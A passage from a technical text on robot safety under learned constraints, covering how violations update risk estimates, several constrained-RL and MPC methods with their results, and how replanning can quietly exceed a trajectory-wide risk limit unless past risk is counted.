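Testing the learned constraint on held-out data can reveal a missing feature if the tests use the right states. In the 1,000-option example, a test on randomly chosen forbidden options would find the learner 99% accurate, while a single test of the planner's chosen option would expose the error. An engineer should therefore let the planner choose its trajectories and check them against the true constraint. The test runs must include wet floors as often as real use does, and the engineer needs new runs whenever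 the planner or the learned constraint changes.

A guarantee that covers every possible selection in advance is much more demanding. Afrin and Shihab tried to certify a limit on how much a search could exploit an ensemble, using school-level maths problems with known answers. Their certificate requires an upper bound on the variance of the ensemble's error. The measured variance was typically 0.017, but with 80 pairs of answers, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, which made the certificate useless. They estimate that a useful certificate would require about 100,000 pairs.

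In the same tests, using an ensemble of five models instead of one brought modest gains. The share of selected answers that were correct rose by 2.8 percentage points, and the selected answers were less overrated. More cautious ways of combining the scores, such as taking the lowest one, did no better than a plain average at picking correct answers. But the language model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so the tests had little room to show a difference.

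Another approach is to make the agent more cautious where its cost estimates are uncertain. In reinforcement learning, a safety critic is a network that predicts the future cost of an action. It may underestimate the cost of unfamiliar actions. A conservative critic therefore raises its estimates, but this can discourage safe actions too. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) instead applies more caution as the critic's uncertainty grows, and doubles the amount if the predicted cost is above average. To judge uncertainty, it estimates how much the critic's parameters would shift if a training example changed slightly, and treats a large shift as a sign of uncertainty.

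The table shows the average reward and cost per episode, in that order, on six simulated tasks:

| Task | No constraint | Ordinary critic | Conservative critic | Uncertainty-aware critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 6.57 / 1.05 | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 | 8.74 / 5.36 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
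| CarButton2 | 7.51 / 10.30 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| FetchReach | −4.36 / 8.19 | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah | 5.71 / 21.82 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

Bethell and colleagues' headline reduction in violations, about 40%, matches the comparison with an unconstrained agent on CarButton1. Compared with the other critics, the uncertainty-aware critic mainly achieves a higher reward at a similar cost. On CarButton2, the ordinary critic had the lowest cost but lost two-thirds of the unconstrained agent's reward, while the uncertainty-aware critic lost none. Many of the differences in cost are smaller than the variation between episodes.

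The extra caution still lowers reward on some tasks. The full method includes a step that fills in costs for the most uncertain actions. On HalfCheetah, the agent earned a reward of 6.64 at a cost of 0.62 without this step. Adding the step reduced the cost to 0.20 but also reduced the reward by 43%.

In all of these tests, the simulator gave the agent the true cost of each step, so the tests don't show how the critic would perform with a misspecified constraint. For example, if the critic couldn't distinguish wet floors from dry ones, it would have plenty of examples that looked like the wet floor, and its uncertainty there would be low. Even if it marked the wet floor as uncertain, it would estimate the missing cost from the most similar examples with low uncertainty, which would mostly come from dry floors.

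## Observed violations, safe steps and replanning

A robot doesn't have to keep its first estimate of the constraint for a whole run. If it can tell whether each step was safe, it can revise the estimate as it goes. Take the earlier example of an unknown violation rate with a Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution. After k violations in n steps, the distribution becomes Beta(0.1 + k, 9.9 + n − k), and the risk at the next step is

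(0.1 + k)/(10 + n).

The chance of a violation at the next step is 1% before the run. After 100 safe steps it is 0.1/110, or about 0.09%. If the first step is a violation, it rises to 1.1/11, or 10%, and it would take 99 safe steps in a row to bring it back to 1%. The chance of at least one violation in the next 100 steps is 22% before the run, 6% after 100 safe steps, and 93% after a violation at the first step.

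The stronger the correlation between steps, the more each observation tells the robot:

| Case | Next-step risk after 100 safe steps | Next-step risk after a violation at step 1 | Expected violations in 100 steps if the robot stops after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent steps | 1% | 1% | 0.63 |
| Rate drawn from Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 0.09% | 10% | 0.22 |
| Fully shared error | 0% | 100% | 0.01 |

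A robot that never stops averages one violation in all three cases. Stopping after the first violation doesn't change the chance of having one, but it prevents the long runs of violations that make a shared error harmful. If the robot notices violations and stops, a shared error therefore leads to both a lower chance of any violation and fewer violations on average than independent errors do.

The robot in the corridor could also slow down instead of stopping. A violation at 0.767 m/s means that the speed limit is lower than that. To return to a 1% risk under the updated posterior, the robot would have to drive at 0.628 m/s.

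### Violations that nobody notices

All of this depends on the robot observing its violations. A bump sensor can detect a collision, but no sensor in a corridor can detect whether people find the robot too fast. Without such a signal, the posterior doesn't change, and a robot with the wrong limit makes the same mistake at step 100 as at step 1. People's feedback after a run can correct only the next one.

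A robot that treats the absence of a reported violation as evidence of safety is worse off, because it can underestimate its risk. If the robot with the beta-distributed rate had no sensor but counted every step without a report as safe, its estimate of the risk would fall to 0.09% after 100 steps, although it had learned nothing and the risk was still 1%.

Like the violations themselves, a sensor's failures to detect them may be independent or correlated across steps. Suppose that people in the corridor complain about a speeding robot only 10% of the time. If each violating step has its own 10% chance of a complaint, then 100 steps without a complaint reduce the chance that the limit is wrong from 1% to about 3 in 10 million. If there is instead a 90% chance that nobody in this building ever complains, the same 100 steps reduce it only to 0.9%.

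### How far one observation reaches

The beta model assumes that every step has the same violation rate, so a safe step anywhere is evidence about every other step. When a constraint varies from place to place, an observation is evidence mainly about nearby states. The table uses the earlier Gaussian-process constraint at two states far from any data, each with a 1% chance of being forbidden. The robot visits the first state and learns only whether it is allowed.

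| Distance to the second state | Its risk if the first was safe | Its risk if the first was forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Half a length scale | 0.5% | 51% |
| One length scale | 0.8% | 19% |
| Two length scales | 0.99% | 2.4% |

A safe step has almost no effect two length scales away, so a robot that has crossed one room a thousand times without a violation has learned very little about the room next door.

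An observation can reduce uncertainty about more distant places if the learner assumes a particular shape for the forbidden region. In a simulated example from the 2020 method of Chou and colleagues, a collision on the right side of the map would remove all the uncertainty on the left, because none of the shapes that could explain the collision covered any of that side. This inference depends on the assumed family of shapes being right.

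### Updating a belief over whole constraints

The method starts from the posterior it built from the demonstrations and narrows it during the run. When the robot finds that a state is safe, the method discards every candidate constraint that forbids that state. When the robot detects a violation, the method discards every candidate that allows the state. It then replans if the current plan no longer looks good. To save time, it can prepare contingency plans for each point where the current plan might turn out to be unsafe.

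In the main test, a simulated quadrotor carried a payload of unknown weight past an obstacle of uncertain size. Chou and colleagues represented the unknown weight as an unknown limit on control effort. From a single demonstration, the learner deduced that the limit was between 97.85 and 100. The quadrotor had sensors that detected collisions and excessive effort. No plan within the 30 steps allowed could satisfy every candidate constraint, so the first plan climbed over every place the obstacle might be, at the risk of exceeding the effort limit.

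They compared this policy with two others. The scenario planner samples constraints and satisfies as many as it can before the problem becomes impossible. The optimistic planner avoids only the region that is certainly forbidden (plus a small buffer) and replans each time it violates the constraint. The table gives the number of violations in two illustrated runs and the average over constraints drawn from the learner's initial posterior.

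| True constraint | Policy with belief updates | Scenario planner | Optimistic planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort limit of 98.55 | 0 | 4 | 15 |
| Effort limit of 98.27 | 1 | 6 | 25 |
| Average over random constraints | 0.54 | 1.30 | 9.10 |

The relative gap is widest in the first run, but that run doesn't test updating after a violation, because the policy's first plan happened to satisfy the true limit and the quadrotor never had to switch plans. In the second run, the quadrotor exceeded the limit at the first step, changed to a contingency plan and reached the goal without another violation. The averages are the fairer comparison, since the other two planners did worse than usual in both runs.

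Chou and colleagues could also predict how often the policy would fail. The first plan satisfied 69.1% of the candidate constraints. The next four plans satisfied 54.9%, 56.3%, 73.9% and 98.0% of the candidates that were still possible when the policy switched to them. The chance of exactly one violation is therefore 0.309 × 0.549, or about 17%, and the same reasoning gives an average of about 0.53 violations per run. The frequencies in 500,000 simulated trials matched these predictions closely. This confirms the calculation, but it doesn't test whether the learner's posterior is accurate, because the true constraints in those trials were drawn from that posterior.

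About 31% of runs still contained at least one violation. The policy aimed to minimize the average number of violations, but it did not limit the probability that a run would have any.

An observed violation can reveal that the model is misspecified when the demonstrations did not. In one test where the posterior was wrong, a robot arm had to move from below a shelf to above it, and on the way it bumped into a box missing from the learner's model. No single box-shaped obstacle could explain both the demonstrations and the contact, so the algorithm added a second box to its model and replanned.

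The arm reached the goal after moving its joints by a total of 8.19 radians. An optimistic planner needed 143.31 radians, because after each collision it ruled out only the stretch of path it had just tried and then explored neighbouring stretches that the same shelf was likely to block.

Robots can also learn about a constraint without violating it. In a third simulation, a quadrotor with a laser scanner could see obstacles up to two metres away, and the planner made sure the quadrotor could always brake before reaching a place that might be forbidden. Its average cost was 1.28, compared with 6.29 for a planner that avoided every possible obstacle from the start and 5.51 for an optimistic one.

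### Learning over repeated runs

If a robot repeats the same task, a mistake in one run can improve the next. *Learning to Satisfy Unknown Constraints in Iterative MPC* (Bujarbaruah, Vallon and Borrelli, 2020) studies this setting using model predictive control (MPC), which replans after every action. The controller estimates the boundary of the allowed region from earlier runs and re-estimates it only after a run with new violations. If enough runs in a row then succeed with the same estimate, the chance of a violation anywhere in a future run is within the permitted risk, with a stated confidence.

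The number of runs comes from the earlier formula for sampled constraints, so bounding the risk at 1% with 95% confidence again takes 299 successes. These runs are stronger evidence than draws from a posterior because they test the learned constraint against the true one, whereas the draws share any errors in the posterior. However, someone has to be able to observe violations, and the robot commits some while it learns. The result also covers only the same task with the same kind of noise.

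In a simulated ten-step task, the measured failure rate was 1% when 30% was permitted and 4% when 50% was permitted, so the bound was very loose. Bujarbaruah and colleagues also tested a stricter version that stays within the region spanned by states already known to be safe. It ruled out further violations because the true region was known to be convex and the noise had a known limit. Its average cost was 4% higher than with full knowledge of the constraint. The two looser estimates had costs 3% and 7% lower than with full knowledge, but they included some states that violate the constraint.

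The stated confidence applies to each estimate separately, so a learner that goes through many estimates is more likely to end up with an unsafe one that passed by luck. The same is true of a planner that tests many plans against the same samples.

*Performance and safety of Bayesian model predictive control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2020) bounds the number of unsafe runs instead. It assumes known constraints and unknown dynamics. At the start of each run, the controller draws one set of dynamics parameters from the posterior and plans as if they were correct until the run ends. If they are wrong, the error affects every step of that run, but the data collected narrow the posterior for later runs.

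They show that the expected number of unsafe runs grows no faster than the cumulative regret, which is the total reward lost through not knowing the dynamics. Their bound on regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of runs. A hundred times as many runs would raise the bound on unsafe runs about tenfold and cut the bound on their share of all runs to about a tenth of its earlier value. The result assumes that a controller that knew the true parameters would keep a safety margin on average. Many of the violations can still come early. In the first runs of a simulated drone search, their controller violated its constraints more than one that used average parameters.

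Later work pools demonstrations from several tasks before the robot acts. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) gives conditions under which a constraint learned this way keeps the agent safe on a new task, but the analysis ignores errors from having a limited number of demonstrations. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) also learns constraints that several tasks share, without knowing what each demonstrator was trying to achieve. Sharing a constraint across tasks gives the learner more data, but an error in the constraint then affects every task.

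### How replanning can undo a guarantee

Replanning with better information can make a robot safer, but it can also break a trajectory-level guarantee, even if every plan meets the limit when the robot adopts it.

Axelrod and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that must keep its collision risk within 0.3. Its first plan meets the limit, and nearly all of the risk comes from the first obstacle. Once the robot has passed that obstacle safely, the rest of the plan carries almost no risk. The planner notices that it has room to spare and switches to a shorter path, again with a risk of 0.3. The chance that the robot survives both stages is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so it collides with probability

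1 − 0.7² = 0.51.

The robot never followed a plan with a risk above 0.3. The fault is that the planner restarted the allowance after each success without counting the risk already taken. After five stages with a risk of 0.3 each, the chance of a collision would be 83%.

The corridor robot can have the same problem. Suppose it learns after each step whether that step was safe. After a safe step at 0.767 m/s, it knows that the limit is at least that high, so staying at this speed adds no risk. A planner that allows a new 1% risk at every step would raise the speed to 0.794 m/s, and then raise it again after each further safe step. By step 100 the robot would be driving at 1.03 m/s, faster than its original best estimate of the limit, and the chance that it had exceeded the limit by then would be about 63%, the same as for the robot in the gusts. Each increase in speed adds a new chance of exceeding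 the limit, so the robot loses the benefit of the shared error.

### Counting the risk already taken

The remedy that Axelrod and colleagues propose is to keep a running total. At every moment, the policy must satisfy

risk already taken + expected future risk ≤ ε.

The first term sums the risk of each past step as the robot estimated it at the time. The second is the risk of the rest of the current plan, given the robot's current information. In the obstacle example, the total for the shorter path would be 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, so the planner would have to reject it. In the corridor with ε = 1%, the first step uses the whole allowance. The robot may continue at 0.767 m/s, because its future risk at that speed is zero, but it may not speed up.

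Adding the risks slightly overestimates the chance of a collision, since the robot only faces the later risk if it avoids a collision at the earlier step. With a first risk of 0.2 and a later risk of 0.1, the sum is 0.3, while the true chance of a collision is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28.

Axelrod and colleagues call a policy that always satisfies this rule absolutely safe. They distinguish this from policy safety, which requires the chance of a collision over the robot's lifetime to be at most ε for every sequence of observations it might receive. Requiring this for every sequence closes another loophole. Suppose a robot with a 1% limit flips a coin, then takes a path with a 1.5% risk on heads and one with a 0.5% risk on tails. Its average risk is exactly 1%, but it knowingly takes a path above the limit half the time.

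Absolute safety is stricter than policy safety because the robot must always have a complete plan that is acceptable on current information. Suppose a robot is heading for two doors, one of which is blocked, and a sensor on the way is certain to show which. Policy safety lets the robot set off without having chosen a door. Absolute safety requires a plan that would still be acceptable if the sensor reading never came, such as stopping before the doors. Axelrod and colleagues prove that the two conditions coincide if an adversary who sees the robot's observations and knows its policy can cut off information at any time. Absolute safety is therefore the sensible condition for a robot whose sensors or radio link may fail.

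Both conditions can become impossible to meet if bad news arrives. A gust may push the robot so close to a wall that every remaining option is too risky, through no fault of the planner. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, accept this and control the average instead. If a plan has a 95% chance of completing a mission safely, its remaining chance will rise in some runs and fall in others, but the overall success rate will still be 95%. They therefore compare each new plan with the old one:

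chance that the new plan stays safe ≥ γ × chance that the old plan would have stayed safe from here.

The guaranteed chance of safety for the whole mission is the first plan's chance of safety multiplied by all the factors γ. With γ = 1, a new plan must be at least as safe as continuing the old one. In the obstacle example, this rules out switching to the shorter path, which had a risk of 0.3, because the old plan had almost no risk left after the first obstacle. If the first plan is 99% safe and the mission requires 95%, then 99 rounds of replanning can each give up about 0.04% of the remaining chance of safety. The robot can always meet the condition by keeping its old plan.

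Wang and Gros prove this for known constraints and noise that is independent at each step, where the current state contains everything relevant about the past. With a learned constraint, the state must include the posterior, because the chance of staying safe also depends on what the robot has learned. The same proof then works if the posterior is correct.

The planner in *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) subtracts the risk of each action from a fixed budget and always reserves enough for an emergency stop, which also carries some risk. If the remaining budget is too small for any plan, the vehicle stops immediately.

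Other planners limit when the robot may change its plan. The planner in *Risk-Aware Motion Planning in Partially Known Environments* (2021) updates a map from measurements along the way and replans only if the update shows a higher risk on the current path. An update that only lowers the estimated risk therefore never leads to a riskier path. But this rule doesn't limit the total risk, because the replacement plan could still receive a full new risk allowance.

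*Adaptive Risk-Certified Event-Triggered Replanning for Dynamic Navigation* (2026) also describes a planner that replans when the estimated risk becomes too high, with a minimum wait between changes. In one simulated scenario, two standard planners collided and this one didn't, though replanning brought only modest gains because the alternatives were about equally risky. If no option meets the risk limit, the planner takes the least risky one. This is reasonable in an emergency, but the original limit then no longer bounds the robot's risk.
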